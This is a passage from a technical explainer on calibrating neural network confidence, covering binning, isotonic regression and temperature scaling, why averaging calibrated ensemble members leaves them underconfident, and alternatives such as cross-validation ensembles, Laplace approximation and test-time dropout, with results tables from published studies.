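Other methods estimate the correction directly from observed frequencies. Histogram binning divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of calibration examples. It then replaces every probability in a bin with the fraction of calibration examples in that bin that belong to the class. The same method can correct the top answer's confidence by replacing it with the accuracy in its bin. If the 1,000 predictions in the earlier ECE table were a calibration set, the three bins would output 0.55, 0.72 and 0.93 for new inputs. Any two inputs in the same bin would get the same confidence, even if the network had correctly given one a higher confidence than the other.

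Isotonic regression chooses the bins and their values together. It finds the step function with the smallest squared error on the calibration labels, on condition that a higher original probability never gets a lower corrected one. The standard algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort the calibration examples by predicted probability and give each one its own label, 0 or 1, as its value.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, merge the two examples into a block and give the block their average.
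3. Repeat with the blocks until the values never decrease.

Suppose the predictions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the labels are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the corrected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A new case with a prediction of 0.9 then gets a corrected probability of exactly 1, based on two examples. A larger calibration set makes such extreme values rarer, but they can still occur at the ends of the range, and log loss is infinite if the true class was given probability 0.

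Both methods were designed for two classes. For more than two, the usual approach is one-versus-rest, which fits a separate correction for each class against all the others, applies them all to a new input, and divides the results by their sum. Because the corrections are independent, they can change which class has the highest probability.

### The 2017 experiments

The experiments of Guo and colleagues did much to make temperature scaling popular. For CIFAR-100 they divided the photographs into 45,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and calibration, and 10,000 for testing. They trained a 110-layer residual network (ResNet-110), a convolutional design with shortcuts between layers, and fitted each correction on the 5,000 images. On the test images, with ECE measured in 15 bins, they found:

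| Correction | ECE | Error rate | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 27.83% | 1.498 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.044 |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% | 1.049 |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% | 1.438 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% | 1.207 |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% | 2.564 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removed most of the measured miscalibration. Vector scaling had 200 parameters but learned almost the same factor for every class, while matrix scaling overfitted the calibration set. Histogram binning achieved a low ECE, but it raised the error rate by seven percentage points and barely improved the log loss.

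Temperature scaling lowered the ECE in 18 of 19 combinations of network and data set, which covered both images and text. The exception was a set of news articles on which the ECE was already below 1%. Other methods sometimes did better, as histogram binning did on photographs of cars, but temperature scaling was usually among the best. Guo and colleagues concluded that simple functions correct miscalibration best.

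### Why networks are overconfident, and whether newer ones still are

Guo and colleagues attributed the overconfidence to the late stage of training described earlier, when a network keeps lowering its log loss by becoming more confident. A larger network can become more confident still. Consistent with this, ECE rose with a network's depth and width and fell when they strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The best temperature also rose as training continued. They did not claim to have shown that any of these factors causes miscalibration.

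In a later theoretical paper, *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) analysed a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so its calibration can be calculated exactly. As they added parameters relative to the amount of data, calibration followed a curve that changed direction instead of steadily getting worse, even when they tuned the penalty on large weights for the best performance. Other theoretical work has found overconfidence in logistic regression with fewer parameters than examples, so excess capacity cannot be the only cause.

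The link between accuracy and overconfidence also weakened as designs changed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) studied 180 image classifiers from 16 families, fitting a temperature for each on a fifth of ImageNet's validation images and measuring ECE on the rest. Even before this correction, several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer, which don't rely on convolutions as earlier designs did, were among the best. They kept their advantage after temperature scaling, so the older networks' overall level of confidence was not their only problem.

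Neither size nor training data fully explained the difference. Within most families, larger networks had slightly higher ECE but made fewer errors. To test the effect of data, Minderer and colleagues compared networks of one convolutional design pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. More images made the networks more accurate, but ECE after temperature scaling showed no clear trend. It was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 for a smaller version of the design, and 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236 for a larger one. The researchers suspected that the architecture itself matters, but they did not isolate which part.

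Newer network designs still need correction. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of calibration methods so far, with nearly 2,000 experiments. Each experiment uses one trained model's stored predictions on one data set, fits every correction on the validation predictions and scores it on the test predictions. The models include older convolutional networks, recent vision transformers, and both classical and recent models for tabular data (data in rows and columns). On eight ImageNet networks, temperature scaling lowered the ECE by an average of 3.2 percentage points. This average combines older and newer networks, so it does not show how much the newest ones gain.

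### What one temperature cannot correct

A single temperature moves all confidences in the same direction, which is a problem when a network is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. Berta and colleagues give the example of a two-class model that predicts 0.6 where the true frequency is 0.5, and 0.9 where it is 0.99. A temperature of about 0.48 raises 0.9 to 0.99, but it also raises 0.6 to 0.70, further from the correct 0.5. Histogram binning could correct both values, given enough calibration data, because it treats them separately.

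A CIFAR-100 network tested by Clarté and colleagues appears to show this pattern. Its ECE was 5.3%. After they chose the temperature that made its average confidence equal its accuracy on the calibration images, its ECE on the test images was still 4.4%. With the averages matched, an ECE of that size probably means that the network was overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. Sampling noise on 5,000 test images is unlikely to account for all of it.

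Using a single temperature can also distort the predicted frequency of a class. Suppose a network gives a rare disease a probability of 0.01 on each of 1,000 scans, which implies about ten cases. If its overconfidence about other scans leads to a temperature of 2, the corrected probability is 0.09, which implies about 90 cases. Platt and vector scaling can offset some of this distortion because they include a shift for each class.

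More flexible functions are also limited because they use only the network's outputs. In the earlier example of two clinics, the network was underconfident at one and overconfident at the other. If its outputs are identical for all the answers, any function g must give them all the same corrected confidence. To raise the confidence at one clinic and lower it at the other, g would also need the name of the clinic or other information about the input. Some researchers have trained a second network to choose a temperature for each input, which in principle could make this distinction.

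Held-out calibration therefore corrects the confidence assigned to a network's outputs without adding information about the input. If an ensemble member trained on digits gives the letter "I" the same logits as a real 1, temperature scaling gives both the same confidence. Like the relabelling described earlier, held-out calibration can reduce only the calibration part of a proper score. A one-to-one function such as temperature scaling leaves the rest of the score unchanged, but a function that merges different outputs, such as binning, can make that part worse.

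Even temperature scaling can change which answers look most doubtful when there are more than two classes. With ten classes, for example, one input might have logits of 4 and 3 for its leading classes and very low logits for the rest, while another has one logit of 4 and nine of 0. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the first input's confidence from 0.73 to 0.62 and the second's from 0.86 to 0.45. A clinic that sends the cases with the lowest confidence to a doctor would now send the second before the first, although the network's answer to each is the same.

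### How the methods rank now

The 2017 histogram binning result shows why a low ECE is a poor basis for choosing a correction. Berta and colleagues therefore rank methods by how much they improve the Brier score. A lower score for the same frozen network proves better calibration, because a correction can improve only that part of the score. This does not hold when comparing different networks. If a correction also destroys useful distinctions, the score gets worse.

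Their 20 image experiments with more than two classes show how much the choice of measure matters. These are average changes relative to no correction, and positive numbers are improvements:

| Correction | Brier score | ECE (points) | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | +0.052 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| Vector scaling | +0.048 | +8.5 | +0.6 |
| Isotonic regression | +0.042 | +7.3 | +0.2 |
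| Temperature scaling | +0.041 | +8.6 | 0 |
| Histogram binning, equal widths | +0.003 | +5.1 | −0.6 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | −0.051 | +6.7 | −10.9 |
| Matrix scaling | −0.101 | −4.2 | −4.4 |

Structured matrix scaling uses the same formula as matrix scaling but adds penalties that keep the parameters small unless the data support larger values. The strength of the penalties depends on the number of classes and calibration examples. Structured matrix scaling ranked first on average across the multiclass tabular and image benchmarks, ahead of a version with one factor per class and ordinary vector scaling. Unpenalised matrix scaling was hardly better than temperature scaling on average, and much worse on images. The 2017 conclusion that simple functions work best therefore needs revising, because a flexible function can do better if its penalties suit the problem.

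These results also weaken one argument for temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro recommend it over matrix scaling for very accurate classifiers because it cannot change the classifier's answers. This prevents any loss of accuracy, but also any gain, such as the 0.8 points that structured matrix scaling achieved on images. They consider it an open question why temperature scaling works so well, since the best correction is generally nonlinear even in very simple cases.

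With two classes, the three best methods on average were Platt scaling applied to logits, quadratic scaling and beta calibration. If ℓ = log(p / (1 − p)) is the logit of the original probability p, their formulas are:

- Platt scaling: σ(aℓ + b)
- Quadratic scaling: σ(cℓ² + aℓ + b)
- Beta calibration: σ(a log p − b log(1 − p) + c)

The extra parameter in the last two lets them correct probabilities near 0 and near 1 differently. Platt scaling did much worse when it used p instead of ℓ. A method that fits a smooth curve instead of a fixed formula came fourth. Smoothness also helped isotonic regression, which did better on average with straight lines between the centres of its blocks than with steps.

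The ranking changes again on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Structured matrix scaling would need about a million parameters there, and Berta and colleagues found it too slow to fit. The best method was ensemble temperature scaling, which needs only one network despite its name. It takes a weighted average of the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes. It improved the Brier score by 0.0042, compared with 0.0032 for temperature scaling.

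On ImageNet, histogram binning with equal counts lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points while improving the ECE by 2.8. The method used ten bins for each class, so the top bin for "goldfish", for example, held a tenth of all the calibration images, although only about one image in a thousand shows a goldfish. Even if all the goldfish were in that bin, its corrected probability would be only about 0.01. The same was true of every other class, so the correction erased nearly all the differences that had identified the right answer.

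How much a correction helps depends mainly on how miscalibrated the model was. In 84 experiments with recent tabular models and more than two classes, the best method improved the Brier score by 0.0003, within the margin of error. Fourteen of the 19 methods had a worse average score than no correction, though for several of them, including temperature scaling, the difference was also within the margin of error. Berta and colleagues used default settings and scored the whole probability vector, so the methods might rank differently for someone who needs only the top answer's confidence. They did not test language models, where each possible next piece of text counts as a class and only a few of these methods are practical.

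## Why averaging calibrated networks makes them underconfident

One way to combine deep ensembles with held-out calibration is to calibrate each member on held-out data and then average the corrected probabilities, but the result is usually underconfident. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated.

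### Two forecasters with different evidence

Suppose the probability of an event depends on two independent signs, s₁ and s₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1:

P(Y = 1) = 0.5 + 0.2(s₁ + s₂)

One forecaster sees only s₁ and the other sees only s₂. When s₁ is +1, the true probability is 0.9 or 0.5, depending on s₂, so the event happens in 70% of these cases and the first forecaster says 0.7. When s₁ is −1, the first forecaster says 0.3. The second forecaster does the same with s₂. Both are calibrated, but their average is not:

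| Signs | Share of cases | Forecasts | Average | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both +1 | 1/4 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both −1 | 1/4 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

When two forecasters each give a probability of 0.7 for independent reasons, those reasons together justify a probability above 0.7. Averaging the forecasts can't produce one, because an average never exceeds the highest forecast.

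The average is still a better forecast than either forecaster's own. Its Brier score is 0.19, compared with 0.21 for each forecaster, even though its calibration error is 0.02 and theirs is 0. Temperature scaling removes this error. The logit of 0.7 is 0.847 and the logit of 0.9 is 2.197, so a temperature of 0.847 / 2.197, or about 0.39, turns 0.7 into 0.9. It also turns 0.3 into 0.1 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The Brier score falls to 0.17, the best possible for someone who sees both signs.

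The members of a deep ensemble see the same input but may learn different features of it. One network might recognise cats mainly by their ears and another by their fur, and each could be calibrated given what it has learned. Real members' features overlap much more than two independent signs do, so averaging normally causes less underconfidence than in this example, and a single temperature won't correct it exactly.

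### How much confidence averaging removes

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived the size of the effect for two classes. They define a score called the deviation from calibration:

DC(p) = E[(Y − p)²] − E[p(1 − p)]

Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is the forecast's Brier score, and the second is the Brier score it would have if its probabilities were correct. DC is positive if the forecast is overconfident on the whole and negative if it is underconfident. It is zero if the forecast is calibrated, or if overconfidence on some inputs cancels underconfidence on others.

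Let p̄ be the average of the members' probabilities on one input, and V their variance. As described earlier, the ensemble's Brier score on that input is lower than its members' average score by V. Averaging also raises the error that the forecast implies by the same amount:

p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + V

DC is the actual error minus the implied one, so averaging lowers it by V twice over:

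DC(p̄) = mean of DC(pₘ) − 2E[V]

The last term, 2E[V], equals the mean squared difference between two members picked at random with replacement. In the example, V is 0.04 when the forecasters differ and 0 when they agree, so E[V] is 0.02 and DC falls from 0 to −0.04.

Suppose both forecasters are overconfident and predict 0.9 or 0.1 when they should predict 0.7 or 0.3. Each has a DC of 0.16. Averaging subtracts 0.16, and the average is perfectly calibrated because its values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 match the true probabilities. If the forecasters are underconfident and predict 0.6 or 0.4, averaging moves DC from −0.02 to −0.03. Averaging therefore tends to improve calibration when the members are overconfident and worsen it when they are calibrated or underconfident. It can also make an ensemble of slightly overconfident members underconfident.

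With more than two classes, the same algebra applies to each class separately. If every member is calibrated for every class, the ensemble is miscalibrated for any class on which the members' probabilities differ.

The effect grows quickly with the first few members. If all pairs of members differ by about the same amount, an ensemble of M members loses (M − 1)/M of the confidence that an infinitely large one would lose, which is half for two members and 80% for five.

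Regression ensembles have the same problem. Suppose Y = s₁ + s₂, where the two signals are now independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A forecaster who sees only s₁ correctly predicts a normal distribution with mean s₁ and variance 1, and the other does the same with s₂. By the mixture formula given earlier, the ensemble's variance averages 1.5, but the mean squared error of its mean is only 0.5. In *Combining predictive distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2013) studied ways to correct pooled distributions whose spread is wrong, and tested them on forecasts of temperatures at Seattle-Tacoma Airport and of stock market returns.

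### Experiments with few training images

Rahaman and Thiery focused mainly on small data sets, where single networks are often badly overconfident. In one experiment, they had only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and calibration together, and they used mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportions. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Mixup lowered the ECE of a single network from 20.7% to about 7% and raised its accuracy from 63.7% to 66.5%. But it makes networks less confident, and often underconfident on ordinary images, so averaging them can make their calibration worse.

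This is what happened in all five data sets for which Rahaman and Thiery give detailed results:

| Data set (images for training and calibration) | ECE, single network | ECE, average | ECE, average then temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (1,000) | 7.3% | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (5,000) | 5.4% | 17.8% | 2.1% |
| Eye scans for diabetic retinopathy (5,000) | 3.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Imagenette, ten classes from ImageNet (1,000) | 14.5% | 18.2% | 3.5% |
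| Handwritten digits (500) | 6.4% | 8.4% | 2.1% |

Averaging improved accuracy and the Brier score in every case, even though it worsened calibration. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to 70.7% and the Brier score fell from 0.464 to 0.431. Fitting a temperature after averaging reduced the Brier score further, to 0.417. However, the fit used only 50 images, and the resulting ECE had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points across different choices of those images.

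The ECE also rose with the size of the ensemble, from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four, 13.4% for eight and 13.9% for fifteen. These increases closely follow the (M − 1)/M pattern, although the identity is for DC, not ECE.

Overconfidence still increased on test images further from the training images, measured in a representation learned without labels. An ensemble can therefore be underconfident on average but overconfident on unusual inputs, and a single temperature can't correct both.

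### Average first, calibrate second

Mixup is not essential to the effect. Rahaman and Thiery also trained networks without it on the full CIFAR-100 training set, which let them compare different orders of averaging and calibration on the same networks:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, uncorrected | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Average of uncorrected networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
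| Single network with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of individually corrected networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

The uncorrected networks were overconfident, and averaging them helped. Once each network had been nearly calibrated, averaging raised the ECE from 2.1% to 13.2%, more than twice the ECE of the uncorrected ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery therefore recommend averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the result, which they call "pool-then-calibrate".

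Applying one shared temperature to all members before averaging worked about as well, provided the temperature was chosen to minimise the log loss of the average. This makes the members slightly overconfident, so their average is roughly calibrated. Scaling after averaging has the advantage that it cannot change the ensemble's answers. Replacing the average with a median, or dropping outlying predictions before averaging, brought no consistent benefit.

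The best temperature was below 1 in all of these experiments, whereas single networks usually need one above 1. Requiring T to be at least 1, the precaution mentioned earlier, would prevent the correction these ensembles needed. Fitting the temperature on training images didn't work, even when Rahaman and Thiery altered the images with different amounts of mixup.

Ranjan and Gneiting had already recommended averaging first. Their method takes a weighted average of the forecasts and recalibrates it with a function based on the beta distribution, which is more flexible than a single temperature.

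### Calibration only on average

In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) reached a similar conclusion using much weaker definitions of calibration. They call a model globally top-label calibrated if its average confidence over a whole data set equals its accuracy. A model can meet this definition even if it is overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when its confidence is low.

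Their first proposition is that if an ensemble and all its members are calibrated in this sense, the ensemble can be no more accurate than its members are on average. This is because confidence equals accuracy for the ensemble and each member, so the limit on an ensemble's confidence noted earlier also applies to its accuracy. An ensemble of globally calibrated members must therefore be underconfident on average if it is more accurate than they are, and that gain in accuracy is usually the reason for building one. Unlike Rahaman and Thiery's identity, this argument covers the top answer's confidence with any number of classes.

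Another proposition shows that averaging preserves a weaker property, global calibration. If every member's average probability for each class matches how often that class occurs, the ensemble's does too. The two forecasters and their average are all globally calibrated, since each gives the event an average probability of 0.5 and the event happens half the time. This check does not detect the ensemble's underconfidence because the errors at 0.7 and 0.3 cancel. Wu and Gales acknowledge that global calibration is only a minimum requirement, and that their propositions do not settle whether members should be calibrated.

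They also constructed a synthetic example with ten members and four classes in which every member is calibrated at every probability, not just on average. Each member groups the cases into random pairs and assigns both cases in a pair the average of their true probabilities. Different members use different pairs, and the ensemble is miscalibrated.

Their CIFAR-100 experiments show how much the effect depends on the member networks. LeNet, a 1998 design, had an ECE of 2.9% as a single network but 11.6% as an ensemble. For DenseNet-121, a newer and more overconfident design, ensembling reduced the ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%. Applying a single temperature after averaging reduced the LeNet ensemble's ECE to 2.2% and made no real difference to the DenseNet-121 ensemble's.

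Combining different designs did not avoid the problem. Wu and Gales calibrated four ensembles, each of a different design, then averaged them with equal weights. The combined ensemble had an ECE of 12.2%, which fell to 2.2% after they applied a further temperature. They chose temperatures by minimising ECE, which can increase log loss. For an ensemble of another design, DenseNet-100, ECE fell from 2.5% to 1.8% but log loss rose from 0.670 to 0.685.

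As individual networks become better calibrated with newer designs, averaging has less overconfidence to remove and is more likely to leave an ensemble underconfident. The old LeNet results may therefore be a better guide than the DenseNet results to ensembles of well-calibrated modern networks.

### Comparing ensembles fairly

Comparing methods by log loss without first correcting their temperatures can also rank them in the wrong order. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, found that ensembles tend to need less correction than single networks, but that leaving T at 1 is still not optimal.

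A clear example is test-time augmentation, which averages a network's predictions over several altered copies of an image. Adding it to deep ensembles on ImageNet seemed to worsen their log loss, but improved it when each method used its best temperature. The extra averaging had probably lowered confidence too far, which hid the improvement in the predictions.

Ashukha and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods by log loss only after temperature scaling. If there is no separate calibration set, they split the test set in half, fit the temperature on one half and measure the loss on the other, then swap the halves. They repeat this with five random splits and average the results.

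In the full CIFAR-100 experiment above, the ensemble's log loss was 0.39 lower than a single network's when neither had been corrected, and 0.30 lower when each had been corrected with its own temperature. Adjusting one number, the temperature, on a single network could therefore have provided about a quarter of the apparent benefit, but the rest required the ensemble.

### Held-out data for the whole ensemble

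Fitting a temperature to the whole ensemble requires labelled examples that no member trained on. The simplest way to get them is to hold out the same set from every member, but then no member can train on those examples. If each member has a different held-out set, as in cross-validation, all but one of the members can train on each example. Every example has then been used to train some member, so engineers can only calibrate the members individually.

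*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* proposes partly overlapping held-out sets as a compromise. It arranges the members in a circle, and each member shares one half of its held-out set with the member on its left and the other half with the member on its right. Every held-out example is new to two neighbouring members, and the average of their predictions can then be used to choose a temperature for the whole ensemble.

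The study tested this on images, molecules represented as graphs, tables of forest data and news articles, with ensembles of four or eight networks. These are the ensembles' ECEs when 5% of the available data was held out:

| Task | No scaling, shared set | Individual temperatures, shared set | Joint temperature, shared set | Joint temperature, overlapping sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
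| Molecules | 2.8% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Forest cover | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| News articles | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 2.8% |

Calibrating members individually made the ensemble's calibration worse on three of the four tasks. A joint temperature was never worse than individual temperatures on the shared set. Compared with no scaling, it was clearly better only for the images, and it raised the ECE for the molecules. The molecule result is hard to interpret because there were only 822 test molecules and the log loss hardly changed.

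Overlapping sets gave a higher ECE than a shared set on three tasks. The identity suggests that this happens because a temperature chosen on pairs tends to correct the full ensemble too little. By the (M − 1)/M rule, averaging two members causes only half of the largest possible loss of confidence, while averaging four causes three quarters and eight causes seven eighths.

Overlapping sets leave more data for training, which matters when the held-out sets are large. When half of the molecules were held out for each member, the ensemble's error rate before scaling was 20.8% with a shared set and 18.9% with overlapping sets. For most purposes, the study recommends a shared set of 1% to 5% of the data, with overlapping sets used only when data are very scarce.

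Held-out data can also determine when to stop training. In the study, stopping when the ensemble's log loss no longer improved gave more accurate ensembles than stopping each member at its own best point. The members trained for longer and generally became worse calibrated individually, but the ensemble's calibration improved on three tasks and stayed about the same on the fourth. Temperature scaling then brought no significant further improvement.

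## What an ensemble needs from the training data

Building an ensemble of M networks requires the full labelled training set, the training recipe (the network's design, the loss and settings such as the learning rate) and M times the computation of a single network. It doesn't require a held-out calibration set, because averaging has no parameters to fit, although held-out labels can be used to correct the ensemble afterwards. Engineers who already have a working recipe don't need validation data either and can train every member on all the labelled data, but then they have no unused examples for checking the ensemble's confidence or fitting a temperature.

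The team that trained a network can usually meet these requirements, but outsiders often can't. The training data may be private, as medical records are, or training may cost more than they can afford. Several other methods require less, but each has drawbacks.

### Why every member trains on all the data

Bagging, an older way to make ensemble members differ, gives each member its own bootstrap sample, which is N random draws with replacement from the N training examples. The chance that all N draws miss a particular example is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as N grows. A bootstrap sample therefore contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. If the training set has 50,000 images, each member trains on about 31,600 different ones, and the rest of its sample is repeats.

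This loss can be worthwhile for other kinds of model. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite Breiman's upper bound on the error of a random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees. The bound depends on how accurate the individual trees are and how strongly their predictions are correlated. Bagging lowers the correlation but makes the trees somewhat less accurate. Models that reach the same solution whenever they train on the same data need bagging or something similar, since otherwise all the members would be identical. Neural networks already differ because of their random starts, so they don't need bagging to create variety, and it leaves each network with less data to learn from.

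Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give this as a possible reason why bagging made their ensembles worse. They add that Lee and colleagues had independently found the same when accuracy was the only goal. How much bagging hurts presumably depends on the task. If accuracy has almost stopped improving with more data, a member that sees 63% of the examples should lose little accuracy.

One argument for resampling is that training every member on the same data doesn't measure how much a result would change if researchers had collected a different sample. Statisticians use the bootstrap to estimate this. If a rare disease appears in only three training scans, and all three are unusual, every member of a deep ensemble learns from the same three. Bootstrapped members would see different combinations of them and might disagree more about the disease.

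### Cross-validation ensembles in medical imaging

Medical researchers often build ensembles whose members train on different data, because cross-validation produces them as a by-product. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into five parts and train five networks. Each network trains on four of the parts (80% of the data) and is tested on the fifth, so any two networks share three quarters of their training examples. nnU-Net, a widely used program for medical image segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which organ or lesion), uses five-fold cross-validation by default and averages the five networks' predictions.

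In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) examined 14 segmentation papers that used ensembles to estimate uncertainty. Ten used cross-validation ensembles, and seven of those called them deep ensembles. To find out whether the difference matters, they trained both kinds with the same network design and settings. Each ensemble had five members, but only in the deep ensemble did every member train on all the available training cases. Training ran for a fixed number of passes through the data, so neither kind used its validation images to decide when to stop.

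They used three data sets in which several experts had outlined the same images. This let them test whether an ensemble was uncertain in the places where the experts disagreed. They measured calibration with the average calibration error, a binned measure similar to ECE:

| Data set | Images | Calibration error, cross-validation | Calibration error, deep ensemble | Correlation with expert disagreement, cross-validation | Correlation with expert disagreement, deep ensemble |
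|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI scans | 19 | 19.3% | 16.7% | 0.544 | 0.545 |
| CT scans | 89 | 19.6% | 18.3% | 0.503 | 0.492 |
| Retinal photographs | 749 | 19.9% | 17.9% | 0.737 | 0.729 |

The two kinds of ensemble segmented the images almost equally well. The deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three data sets, and the differences were statistically significant. Kirscher and colleagues also ranked cases by how much the members disagreed, as a hospital might to choose which ones to send to an expert. The deep ensembles did slightly better here too, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

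The cross-validation ensembles more closely matched the experts' disagreement on the CT scans and retinal photographs. The advantage was statistically significant but only about 0.01 in correlation. Kirscher and colleagues suggest that giving members different data partly imitates the differences between experts. They recommend deep ensembles for deciding which cases to refer and cross-validation ensembles for representing ambiguity in the images.

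Each cross-validation member trained on less data and on a different subset, and either could have caused the worse calibration. An ensemble whose members all trained on the same 80% would show which did. In practice, a team that has already run cross-validation to estimate accuracy can use those networks as an ensemble without further training, while a deep ensemble would require training five more networks to reduce the calibration error by one to three percentage points.

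### When training data are few

Deep ensembles don't require anyone to set examples aside, and averaging can help when the data set is small, as it did in Rahaman and Thiery's experiments. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues demonstrated their method on only 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, and found that combining networks improved the predictions most in regions far from those points. But fitting a curve in one dimension is far easier than most tasks, and averaging can't produce good predictions from networks that have all learned badly.

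Molecular chemistry provides a harder test, since each label can require a laboratory experiment. Gruich, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction*, trained ensembles of five graph networks on eight data sets. They compared them with a single evidential network, which learns to output an estimate of its own uncertainty along with its prediction. The errors below are root-mean-square errors divided by the standard deviation of the training values, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. Coverage is the share of test values inside the ensemble's 90% intervals:

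| Property | Training molecules | Error, evidential network | Error, ensemble | Coverage, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar-cell efficiency | 272 | 0.85 | 1.44 | 34% |
| Hydration energy | 513 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 66% |
| Solubility in water | 902 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 36% |
| Inhibition of the enzyme BACE1 | 1,210 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 48% |
| Inhibition of the enzyme CDK2 | 1,648 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 59% |
| Solubility in fat | 3,360 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 66% |
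| Blocking of a heart ion channel | 6,690 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 54% |
| Acidity | 6,996 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 84% |

On the smallest data set, the ensemble's error was 69% higher than the evidential network's, and worse than a constant guess. As with the Brier score, averaging the members' predictions cannot raise the squared error above the members' average, so the members must have been at least as bad on average.

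Gruich and colleagues conclude that 272 molecules are too few to train the members reliably. The small dataset is probably not the whole explanation, since a single network with dropout, a method described below, had an error of only 0.83 on the same data. All the figures for solar cells are also rough, because the test set contained just 34 molecules. Even with the larger acidity dataset, one of the five repetitions of the experiment had an error of 1.21, while the others ranged from 0.49 to 0.66.

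The low coverage is weak evidence about small data sets, because Gruich and colleagues trained the members on squared error alone. The intervals therefore leave out measurement noise, as in the song-year test described earlier. Coverage was also lower with 6,690 molecules than with 513. Giving each member a learned variance, as the 2016 algorithm does, would widen the intervals but might not raise coverage enough. The evidential network estimates the noise, yet its 90% intervals covered 79% of the values for solar cells and only 41% for acidity.

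### Fine-tuning several copies of one network

Many users start from a network that someone else has pretrained on a large general data set, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own labelled examples. To build an ensemble, they can fine-tune several copies and average their predictions, giving each copy a different random order of examples and different random starting weights in any newly added layers. This requires labelled data for the new task and weights that the user can change, but not the original training data. Fine-tuning M copies usually takes far less computation than pretraining M networks, although each prediction still requires M runs.

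Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network vary less than separately trained networks. If the pretrained network never learned to distinguish two similar diseases, for example, all the copies start with that weakness, and a small fine-tuning set may not correct it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that language models with a longer shared training history disagreed less, and the same may well apply to fine-tuned copies of other networks. Agreement among such copies is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement among networks trained separately from scratch.

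### Laplace approximation

A user who has one trained network and its training data can estimate the uncertainty in its weights without training any more networks. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior distribution over the weights with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights θ\*:

p(θ | data) ≈ N(θ\*, −H⁻¹)

H, the matrix of second derivatives of the log posterior at θ\*, measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights change. If changing a weight slightly makes the fit much worse, the data constrain that weight tightly, and the distribution is narrow in that direction. For a single weight with H = −100, the standard deviation is 1/√100 = 0.1. With ten times as many similar examples, H would be about −1,000 and the standard deviation about 0.03. The user then draws sets of weights from the distribution and averages their predictions.

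Apart from the prior's contribution, H is a sum over the training examples. An accurate Laplace approximation therefore requires the training data, as Wang and Ji (2024) point out in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*. The full matrix is also too large to compute for most networks, since a million weights would give it a trillion entries. Practical versions keep only its diagonal or some of its blocks, or treat only the last layer as uncertain. Even an exact calculation would describe only one peak of the posterior.

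### Dropout at test time

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step to reduce overfitting. It is normally turned off after training, but test-time dropout leaves it on, runs the network many times on the same input, and treats the varying outputs as the predictions of an ensemble. This requires no data after training and no second network, but the network must have been trained with dropout. Mehrtash, Abolmaesumi and colleagues (2020), in *PEP*, note that many modern designs omit dropout because another technique, batch normalisation, makes it unnecessary.

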